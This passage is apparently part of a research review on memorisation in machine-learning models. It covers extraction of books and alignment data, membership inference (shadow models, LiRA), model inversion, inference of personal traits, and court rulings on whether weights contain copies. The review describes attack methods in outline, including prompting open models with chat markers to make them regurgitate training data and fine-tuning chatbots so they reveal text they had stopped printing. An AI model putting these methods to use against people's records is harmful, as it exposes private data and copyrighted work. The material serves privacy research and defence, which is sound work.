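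They also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, a co-author of the commercial-chatbot study, has sharply criticized this number and says that people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked about the paper. The measure counts any run of five or more matching words, far below the 37-word standard. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" counts wherever it occurs in the book if a single output contains it. The summaries follow the order of the original sentences, so they may also lead a model towards the original wording. The researchers removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't exclude subtler hints.

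The paper's breakdown shows how much the result depends on the threshold. When the researchers fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, the five-word measure covered 48.5% of a book on average. About three quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, while 5.6%, or roughly 3% of the text, were in runs of 50 or more. Some books are far above that average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

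Cooper says that the paper lacks the control experiments needed to tell how many of the short matches are false positives. Liu and colleagues report two controls, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with outputs generated for those books. They estimate that the level of chance matches is well below their results. As described, neither control runs the whole procedure on a comparable book that the models could not have seen. Two other results in the paper weaken the objection that the summaries gave the text away. The same kind of prompt produced only 7.4% coverage from GPT-4o before fine-tuning. Also, 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt summarised.

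The long matches are good evidence that fine-tuning makes memorised text recoverable again, and Cooper accepts them as genuine. The short matches are ambiguous, because a model fine-tuned to write literary prose may also get better at predicting ordinary literary phrases. The claim that models can reproduce most of a typical book therefore remains unproven.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 405B supports the view that chatbot training hides memorised text without removing it. Meta publishes versions of this model from before and after that training. On the five-word measure, the earlier version reached 92.0% coverage, with one run of 2,680 words. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chatbot version, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

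Liu and colleagues also tried to establish whether the models had learned the books from quotations and excerpts on the web or from complete copies. They searched two collections of web text, totaling over 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest matches from each book. About 61% of the matches were missing from both collections, as were about 90% of those longer than 150 words. However, 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books.

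The 90% figure makes the evidence for complete copies look stronger than it is. When the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation, the share of the longest matches missing from the two web collections fell to about 13%. These collections also aren't the ones OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek used, so a passage missing from them may still have been on web pages those companies collected. The researchers call the evidence circumstantial.

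### The data that shapes a finished model

After the main phase of training, developers train a model further on smaller, carefully chosen sets of questions and answers to make it follow instructions, refuse certain requests or solve mathematical problems. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this alignment data. It is expensive to assemble, and a rival who recovered it would gain part of the developer's advantage.

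Their method relies on the markers that separate a user's words from the model's replies. These markers first appear in the later stages of training. When the researchers gave an open model only the opening marker, it tended to generate a user's question and then answer it. They collected a million such texts from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 question-and-answer examples that its developers published from one stage of its training.

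Barbero and colleagues compared the model's output with its training data character by character and found almost no memorisation. But in one case the model had reproduced a multiple-choice problem with the same question, worked solution and answer, changing only the wrong options. The pair scored 0.70 on character similarity, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9. The researchers therefore used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same pair scored 0.986 on this measure. Using a cut-off of 0.95, the researchers estimate that character matching undercounts the recovered data by at least a factor of ten.

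Similarity of meaning is weaker evidence than 50 identical tokens. A model that has learned to write school mathematics problems may well produce something close to one of 939,000 examples by chance. Comparing its output with similar questions it had not trained on would have shown how often this happens. The researchers also chose the cut-off for similarity by judging samples by eye.

A competitor, though, would care more about how well a model trained on the recovered data performs. The researchers trained a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 930,000 of the generated texts and compared it with one trained on the original data. The two did about equally well on most of eight benchmarks, but the model trained on generated texts was clearly worse at following instructions (0.50 against 0.66) and somewhat worse on one of the mathematics tests.

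The researchers found the same kind of leak after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. This method doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the questions. Yet Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained this way, output some of its training questions word for word, and its probability of generating certain questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training. The researchers don't know why this happens.

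All these results come from open models. Providers of closed models insert the markers themselves and don't let customers control them, so an outsider would first have to imitate the markers' effect.

### Personal details, code and records that occur once

In the Enron experiment by Luo and colleagues, the conventional model had at least an even chance of producing each of 213 email addresses within 10,000 tries. For 139 of them, the chance was at least 99%, which requires a success rate of about 1 in 2,200 per try. Phone numbers leaked far less often. Of 3,000 numbers, the model had at least an even chance of producing only 5, and at least a 99% chance for 3 of those. The diffusion model with 8 billion weights had at least an even chance of producing 23.

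Work addresses are often predictable, so guessing may explain part of the gap between addresses and phone numbers. As a check, the researchers showed that one of their diffusion models gave higher probabilities to Enron emails than to messages from a separate collection of spam. This supports memorisation in general, but spam differs from office email in many ways, and the comparison doesn't measure how many of the addresses a model could have guessed without memorising them.

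*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from real projects, after finding that leading models reproduced the reference solutions almost word for word. This shows that extraction did not end with the models in the two book studies, which all came out before 2026 and now have successors. But the solutions are public code, so the finding is weak evidence about whether models would reproduce passwords or access keys that a programmer left in a file by mistake.

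Such keys need a different standard of proof from prose. A 40-digit hexadecimal key has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, so a single exact match would be enough to show that the model had memorized it, even though the key is much shorter than a 37-word passage. A thief couldn't use a near match, because a key with even one wrong character doesn't work.

In medical notes, the greater difficulty is ruling out guesswork. Notes are full of standard phrases, and a model given a patient's list of drugs can often infer the diagnosis without having been trained on the record. To distinguish extraction from inference, a tester would need comparable notes from patients outside the training data, as in the matched comparison by Cooper and colleagues.

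The results on books are a poor guide to how often a model will leak a record that occurs once in its training data. A bestseller appears in the training data many times, as complete copies, excerpts and quotations. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced. The earlier scaling study of GPT-Neo likewise found that few of the passages that occurred only a handful of times could be extracted. An outsider also knows how a famous novel begins and can check the output against a printed copy, but usually has neither the opening words of a stranger's medical letter nor a way to tell its real details from invented ones.

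Single records are still not safe. A small network completed a social security number that had occurred in only one sentence of its training data, and a failed extraction is not evidence that the weights hold nothing. The Enron result is closer than the book studies to the case of a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages, because the models trained on the emails last. Even in one pass through the emails, a model may train on the same address many times, because an address can appear in many messages.

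The book studies do apply to private records in one respect. The chatbot versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B output little of their memorised text until someone fine-tuned them. A model's refusal to print a record is therefore weak evidence that the record is gone, especially where customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights.

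## Inferring whether a record was in the training data

Extraction fails on most private records, but someone who already has a copy of a record can ask the narrower question of whether the model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines this problem, called membership inference, as a game.

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
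2. The challenger tosses a coin. Heads means picking a record from the training set, and tails means drawing a new one from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, queries the model, and says which way the coin fell. The attacker may also draw other records from the population.

Random guessing is right half the time, so any leak would let an attacker score above 50%. Training and non-training records must come from the same population. Otherwise, an attacker could win by spotting a difference between the two groups, without querying the model.

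Membership alone can be sensitive, even though the attacker learns nothing new about the record's contents. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of its patients with one disease to choose their drug doses. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. Membership also matters to copyright owners and to researchers who want to know whether a model was trained on the test they are about to give it.

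### Shadow models

Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on than about other records. An outsider doesn't know how large the difference is for a given model, so Shokri and colleagues measured it on imitations of the model, which they called shadow models.

The attacker first collects records that resemble the hidden training data. If none are available, the attacker can make them up by starting from a random record, changing it repeatedly, and keeping the changes that raise the target model's confidence. The attacker then trains several shadow models on these records, ideally with the same commercial service that trained the target. Since the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can query every model with records from inside and outside its training set, label the answers "in" or "out", and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Finally,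 they query the target with the record in question and give its answer to the classifier, which predicts whether the record was in the target's training data.

Shokri and colleagues tested this inference on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 retail records. The median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. When the shadow models were trained on synthetic data, it was still 90% for Google. On hospital discharge records from Texas, accuracy exceeded 70%.

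Much of this setup turned out to be unnecessary. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that an attacker can come surprisingly close to the same accuracy by guessing that every record with a low loss was in the training data. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used one shadow model instead of several and no longer required the attacker to know the target model's structure.

### The likelihood-ratio test

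A single loss cut-off does not account for some records being much easier than others. A model may label an ordinary photograph of a horse with high confidence without having trained on it, and a strange one with low confidence even after training on it many times. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues therefore uses a separate standard for each record.

The attacker trains many shadow models, 256 in most of the experiments, so that half include the record and half don't. This is the same with-and-without comparison that underlies counterfactual memorisation. The attacker notes the probability *p* that each model gives to the record's correct label and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. They fit one curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, then query the target and compute

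Λ = height of the "in" curve at the target's value / height of the "out" curve at that value

Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 99.6%, which converts to 5.5. For a strange photograph, the "in" models might average 6 and the "out" models 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Λ is then e³, or about 20, which is good evidence of membership. For an ordinary photograph, the averages might be 6 and 5.8. The same answer then gives a Λ of 0.92, which is almost no evidence either way.

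A version that needs less compute uses only "out" models and estimates how often they would be as confident as the target. The attacker can train all the shadow models before knowing which records to test, and the attack is only slightly weaker.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

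The loss threshold has a similar defect in practice. On an image classifier, it was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions of membership should have been most reliable. It was much more accurate on the images with the highest loss, which were all non-members.

They therefore recommend fixing a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attack wrongly flags) and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members it correctly flags). The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The last two columns show results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

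| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as in Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

LiRA improves average accuracy only modestly, but it finds many times more members of the training set at low error rates. It found 1.4% of members when tested on a small language model trained for 20 passes over its text.

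### How often a flag is right

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare among the candidates. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the candidates are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 10 members and 1 non-member, so 91% of its flags are correct. If only one candidate in a thousand is a member, a million candidates include 1,000 members and 999,000 non-members. The attack still flags 10 members, but also 999 non-members, so 1% of its flags are correct.

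The right proportion depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who tests a neighbour they know attends the clinic starts with much better odds than one who tests everyone in the city.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the LiRA experiments with members making up 10% or less of the candidates. They trained the target models with standard techniques against overfitting (fitting the training data much better than new data). They set the cut-off from shadow models alone, since a real attacker has no labelled members of the target's training set. The share of flagged records that were actually members often fell from nearly 100% to much lower levels. The set of flagged records also changed considerably when the researchers retrained the models with different random seeds, although the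 overall ranking of records was steadier. The attacks used 256 shadow models and data from the same source as the target's, so a typical attacker would do worse.

These results weaken the case for treating a single flag as proof that a record was in the training data, but they don't show that well-trained models protect everyone's records. Only differential privacy, which restricts how much any one record can affect training, guarantees a limit on the success of every such attack.

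### The dispute over language models

LiRA needs many models trained like the target, and training even one large language model is very expensive. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that suitable data for training these models are hard to assemble. Researchers have mostly used scores that need only the target's token probabilities instead. One score divides the loss on a text by the text's size after compression, since repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens.

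Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and were trained on the Pile. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No type of text except computer code gave an AUC above 0.6.

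The researchers attribute the failure partly to how developers train these models, making about one pass through an enormous amount of text. Overlap between texts also makes it less clear what counts as a member of the training set. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared somewhere inside it. When the researchers changed a few tokens in a training text, the attacks classified it as a non-member with high confidence, although nearly all of its information was unchanged.

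Earlier papers had nonetheless reported success. Many took members from before a model's training cut-off and non-members from after it, even though both should come from the same population. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, contrasts Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 with pages from after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote a program that looks for dates in the text and never queries a model. At a 5% false-positive rate, it found 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A simple classifier based on word choice found 94.7%.

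Das and colleagues beat the published attacks in this way on all eight test sets they examined. A one-month gap was enough to leave traces, since scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline. The published attacks may still have detected some real membership signal, but we can't tell from these test sets.

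It remained unclear whether membership in language models is inherently hard to detect or whether the low-compute attacks were too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this by running LiRA at a scale nobody had tried. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 of them as references in each main attack. They chose members at random from one collection of web text, so attacks could not use dates to tell members from non-members.

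With one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. For a model with 140 million weights it was 0.683, whereas the attacks tested by Duan and colleagues scored about 0.51 on a Pythia model of similar size. The training data differ, but the gap suggests that the lower score was partly due to weak attacks. Repetition helped the attacker. Training a 44-million-weight model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

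Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 examples that LiRA most strongly marked as members of the 140-million-weight model's training set. Of these, 713 were members, whereas guessing would have found about 500. If one candidate in a hundred had been a member instead of one in two, flags of this quality would have been right about 2% of the time. None of the 713 could realistically be extracted, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of recovering the next 50 tokens.

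Recent work on larger open models reached similar results. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. They confirmed that a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. They then ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. No attack beat the old compression score, which had an average AUC of 0.68, but only 0.59 on text from the main phase of training. Collections of curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, so the choice of comparison texts can matter more than the choice of attack.

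*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires access to the model's weights. It trains a copy of the model further, rewarding it for completing the candidate texts, on the theory that the copy will relearn familiar text more easily. On Wikipedia articles chosen to reduce date differences between members and non-members, the AUC was 0.606, compared with 0.543 for the best method that left the model unchanged. The AUC of 0.924 on scientific papers is less convincing because the non-members were later papers, so date differences could again explain the result.

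### Reconstructing a typical input

Unlike membership inference, which starts with a record, model inversion starts with a class, such as one person's name in a face-recognition system, and searches for an input that the model strongly associates with that class. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed facial features from a model's confidence scores alone, according to *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026). The basic method repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the model's confidence that it shows the chosen person. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) describes the results of these early attacks on simple models as coarse monochrome images.

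Later attacks use a second network that generates realistic images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that the attacker adjusts the generator's random inputs, rather than the pixels, until the target model assigns the output to the chosen person with high confidence. Every candidate image then looks like a plausible face, but some of its detail comes from the generator's training data.

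Shokri and colleagues stress that inversion yields features characteristic of a class. It does not produce an actual training record or determine whether a given record was in the training data. A typical image of an aeroplane harms nobody, but when the class is one named person, the typical image may be recognisable.

Published tests may also understate how much models leak. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, adapted existing attacks to each target with simple changes. On FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, and it rose most for the defences with the strongest reported privacy. The measured rate also depended on the classifier used to check whether a reconstructed face matched the right person. Models that better resisted small, deliberately misleading changes to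 their inputs tended to leak more, and it is not known whether a practical defence can avoid this trade-off.

### Deducing traits from a person's writing

A language model can also reveal things about people whose records it never trained on. Someone who complains online about night shifts, a crowded ward and a broken pager probably works in a hospital, and a model that has learned how people write about their jobs can infer this from the posts without having memorised anything about that person. *SPARC* (2026) reports that Staab and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 520 real Reddit profiles and eight kinds of personal attribute.

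Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, built a system that infers personal attributes from people's posts and links its inferences to the posts behind them. It was correct 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, a set of artificial profiles, and 84.6% on a second dataset, PANDORA. Simpler methods that give a model the plain text can do about as well on SynthPAI, so the main advance is the supporting evidence, which the system supplied for over 98% of its predictions. Users could use this evidence to find and rewrite the few posts that reveal a trait without deleting their whole history.

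Conversations with chatbots can also provide clues. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that they routinely contain sensitive details and that the leakage can build up over repeated exchanges. Comparatively little research addresses the problem, about 5.8% of published work according to *Position* (2025).

Removing a person's records from the training data would not prevent this kind of inference. Shokri and colleagues showed why in 2016 with a medical example. If a model has learned that a visible trait often accompanies a genetic risk, anyone can apply the correlation to a stranger who never gave the model's developer any data.

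## Whether a model contains the data it was trained on

Some people say a large model stores its training data, while others say it holds only statistics about language. The difference matters for privacy and copyright law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, but a company can only delete data it holds. Copyright law restricts copying, so a model that contains a novel may itself be an unlawful copy.

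### Statistics without records

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that language models store no personal data. Its example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). Software splits the name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model has no entry for the whole name. It has only learned tendencies, such as that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). These tendencies depend on billions of weights. Nobody can fully interpret these weights, or adjust them individually without risking damage to the rest of the model.

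The Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore all of a model's training data the way the right key restores an entire encrypted text.

The legal part of the argument relies on earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, which a fragment such as "ller" does not. The court also disregards ways of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. According to the Commissioner, extraction attacks may be both illegal and disproportionate, since they need expertise, may break German law, and require the original training data to confirm a match. The Commissioner dismisses the reported $200 cost of the 2023 attack on ChatGPT because it covers only the queries,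 not the labour or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

### Compressed files

A compressed file, like a language model, has no readable records, but it contains the original document because a program can restore it. Every ordinary text file reuses the same small set of characters and stores information in their order, so the fact that tokens recur in many words doesn't show that a model lacks a text. The model can preserve the order of the tokens by giving the right next token a high probability at each step.

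Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) reach a similar conclusion for US copyright law in *The Files are in the Computer*. They call regurgitation a symptom of memorisation, not its cause, because the prompt brings out text that was already in the weights. On their view, a model that has memorised a work is legally a "copy" of it. They do not extend this to everything a model trains on, since much of what it learns is general.

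The Commissioner is right that nobody can restore the whole training set from a model, and the capacity estimates support this. But a model could still contain some of its training text, just as a damaged archive still contains the files that survive.

### What the prompt supplies

If the output depends on the prompt, the prompt might be the real source of the text. One way to check is to compare the information in the prompt with the information in the output.

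Given the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book, or about 61,000 words. English prose carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so at six characters per word, including the space, the output contains about 370,000 bits. An opening of 50 words has about 300 characters, which supply only 2,400 bits even at eight bits each, as in an ordinary text file. The repeated requests to continue added almost no information, because they contained none of the book's text.

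Trying many prompts and keeping the one that works also adds little information. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to start reproducing the same book, and choosing one of 258 prompts conveys about 8 bits. Nearly all the text must therefore have come from somewhere other than the prompt. The provider's software could in principle have looked it up, but the open model Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar result without any provider's software.

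Short passages are harder to judge. In the standard test, the prompt and the target passage are both 50 tokens long, so comparing their lengths doesn't show whether the model contains the passage. A more useful test gives the same prompt to a comparable model that never trained on the passage. Suppose that model gives each correct token a probability of one in eight. Encoding the passage with it would take 3 bits per token, or 150 bits in all. If the model under test gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, encoding the passage would take only about 8 bits. Both models had the same prompt, so the 142-bit difference comes from what the model under test learned about this passage or very similar ones. For a passage that simply counts upwards, both models would predict nearly every token, and the difference would be close to zero.

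The name "Mia Müller" would also score close to zero, because Müller is a very common surname and any model of German can complete it. This example favours the Commissioner's position. A memorised telephone number would be harder to reconcile with that position, because no pattern in the language predicts its digits.

The comparison is not valid if someone who knows the answer searches for a prompt that produces it, because the search can put the information into the prompt. This must have happened when Llama 2 13B produced a remark made after its training ended.

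It is therefore misleading to call a large model as a whole a "repository", but some models contain particular passages in the sense that a compressed file contains a document.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that models trained on personal data do not always count as anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case (Opinion 28/2024; EDPB, 2024). Anonymity depends on the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and on the likelihood that queries produce such data. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that both must be "insignificant" and that the company responsible has to show this with evidence.

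The test largely avoids the argument about storage, because an authority can examine what people can extract from a model without deciding what form that information takes inside. It also lets a developer prove that a particular model is anonymous. But it is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg claim that no language model stores personal data. Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI) agrees with the Board on this point. Its 2025 *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* starts from the premise that such models may contain personal data.

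### Song lyrics and melodies in Munich

The Munich I Regional Court ruled on memorised lyrics in November 2025. GEMA, which manages rights for German composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over nine songs. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so GEMA did not have to prove this from the model's output.

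According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simple requests for a song's lyrics or chorus made ChatGPT reproduce large parts almost word for word, with most of the errors near the beginning or end. The court considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that a work can be fixed in a model's probability values, just as it can in other technical forms, and that the plaintiff, GEMA, did not need to show where in the model the lyrics were. It found that both the memorisation and the output infringed copyright.

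EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. The court refused to apply it to the memorised lyrics. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, the judgment still allows training under the exception if it doesn't lead to memorisation. That condition is difficult to meet, since developers can't know in advance which passages a model will memorise.

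Critics object to the court's treatment of the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues in its first part that the legally sensitive act is the output, and says in its second that the evidence came from highly specific prompting. The objection about prompting is weak, because a model given the name of a song still has to supply the lyrics. The argument about outputs is stronger, because a court could protect songwriters by prohibiting the output without deciding whether the weights are a copy.

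OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports the company's argument that models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies for retrieval. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026, and there seems to have been no decision since.

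In July 2026 the same chamber of the regional court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, which runs a music generator. According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno argued that these prompts had narrowed the possibilities so much that similar music was likely. Lyrics limit a song's rhythm but leave its melody almost entirely open, so a recognisable tune in the output is good evidence that the model contained it. The court found that Suno had copied the songs during training in the United States, and that the model and its outputs reproduced them in Germany.

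### An agreed fact in London

The High Court in London seemed to reach the opposite finding a week before the OpenAI ruling. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, the judge wrote that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty had not claimed that it did. Getty instead argued that a model is an "infringing copy" if making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if the weights contain no copies.

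The judgment is poor evidence about memorisation in image models because neither side tested for it. Getty had also dropped its other copyright claims. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that the evidence indicated that the training took place outside the UK, and that Stability had agreed to block the prompts that produced the disputed images.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* describes as a pure question of law. Getty could win the appeal without showing that Stable Diffusion stores any images. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to the appeal as current on 23 November.

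### Missing evidence in the United States

In 2025, two US trial judges ruled on whether training language models on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge found fair use on the evidence before him, but warned that a flood of AI-written works could change the result in a case with stronger evidence.

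Ahmed and colleagues note that both judgments remarked on the lack of convincing evidence that the models could output substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books. Neither court therefore had to decide the legal consequences of a model being able to output a whole novel. The later extraction of nearly complete books from one of Anthropic's models would have been relevant to that question, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised the books in *Bartz*, because success varied greatly from one book to another.

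*Bartz* ended in a settlement. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), the law on generative AI is still being decided in the trial courts, where the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are pending. In the first appeal ruling on AI training and fair use, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, the court ruled against the developer of a legal search tool. The tool returned existing passages rather than writing new text, and the judges expressly excluded generative AI from their ruling.

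### A possible answer from the EU's highest court

In the Court of Justice's first generative-AI case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 an advocate general, who advises the judges before they rule, recommended that they not answer the questions about training. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, his reason is that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

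Szpunar nevertheless discussed training at length and concluded that the text-and-data-mining exception generally covers it, unless rights holders opt out. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he describes some of his views on these hypothetical questions as provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow his advice, they will not decide whether a trained model is a copy. Their ruling is about six months away, according to tv3.lt's *Kur baigiasi DI laisvė?*.

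### Deletion requests

Under the Hamburg view, if a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can demand access, correction or deletion for the system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. The operator could comply by filtering the answers.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that the GDPR continues to apply after training if a model has memorised data about an identifiable person. A deletion request could then apply to the model's weights. Filtering alone would not remove that person's data, and fine-tuning has brought back text that chatbots had stopped producing. The developer would have to retrain the model without the data or try to make the model unlearn it.

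It is hard to tell whether a model's weights contain a particular person's record. The person usually can't prove it by querying the model, and a failed extraction doesn't show that the record is absent. The Board's test puts the burden of proof on the company, but it covers the model as a whole, so a company that fails it still doesn't know whose records the weights contain. To answer an individual request, the company could compare the probability its model gives the record with the probability from a similar model trained without that record, but this requires a suitable second model.

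### Publishing the weights

If weights contain no copies, a developer can distribute them with little legal risk from the training data. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* concludes that, under the London judgment, importing such a model into the UK is not secondary infringement even if its developer copied protected works abroad. The Hamburg Commissioner says that a company does not process personal data by keeping a model on its own server, and that a developer's unlawful training does not make the company's use unlawful.

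If a model's weights contain copies of its training data, every download may be another copy. Training abroad would then offer little protection, since the Munich court found a reproduction in Germany within a model that Suno had trained in the United States. Companies that adopt someone else's model would also have more to check. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* describes a regulatory view that, if personal data could be extracted from the model, these companies must examine whether its training complied with the GDPR, which would take considerable effort.

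*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as the means of reaching the data, so whether a model holds personal data depends on which prompts people are reasonably likely to use in each application. By that reasoning, the same weights could count as free of personal data inside a narrow customer-service tool but as containing it once anyone can download them. A developer who publishes weights gives up control over the prompts and output filters, and cannot carry out later deletion requests on copies that other people already have.

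## Limiting what a model memorises

Nobody can recall every copy of a published model, so developers have the most control over a record before and during training. Before training, they can delete the record, or at least its duplicates. During training, they can limit how much any one record changes the weights. After training, they can try to erase it from the weights, or leave it there and block answers that contain it.

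### Removing duplicates

Repeated passages are much easier to extract than passages that occur once, so deleting the repeats should reduce how much can be extracted. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. They built one tool that deletes any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, and another that removes documents nearly identical to another.

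According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers then trained one model with 1.5 billion weights on the original collection and another on each cleaned version. When given no prompt, models trained on uncleaned data copy over 1% of their output word for word from the training text. The models trained on cleaned data did so about a tenth as often. They also needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better. The best argument for deduplication is therefore that it improves privacy without making the model less capable.

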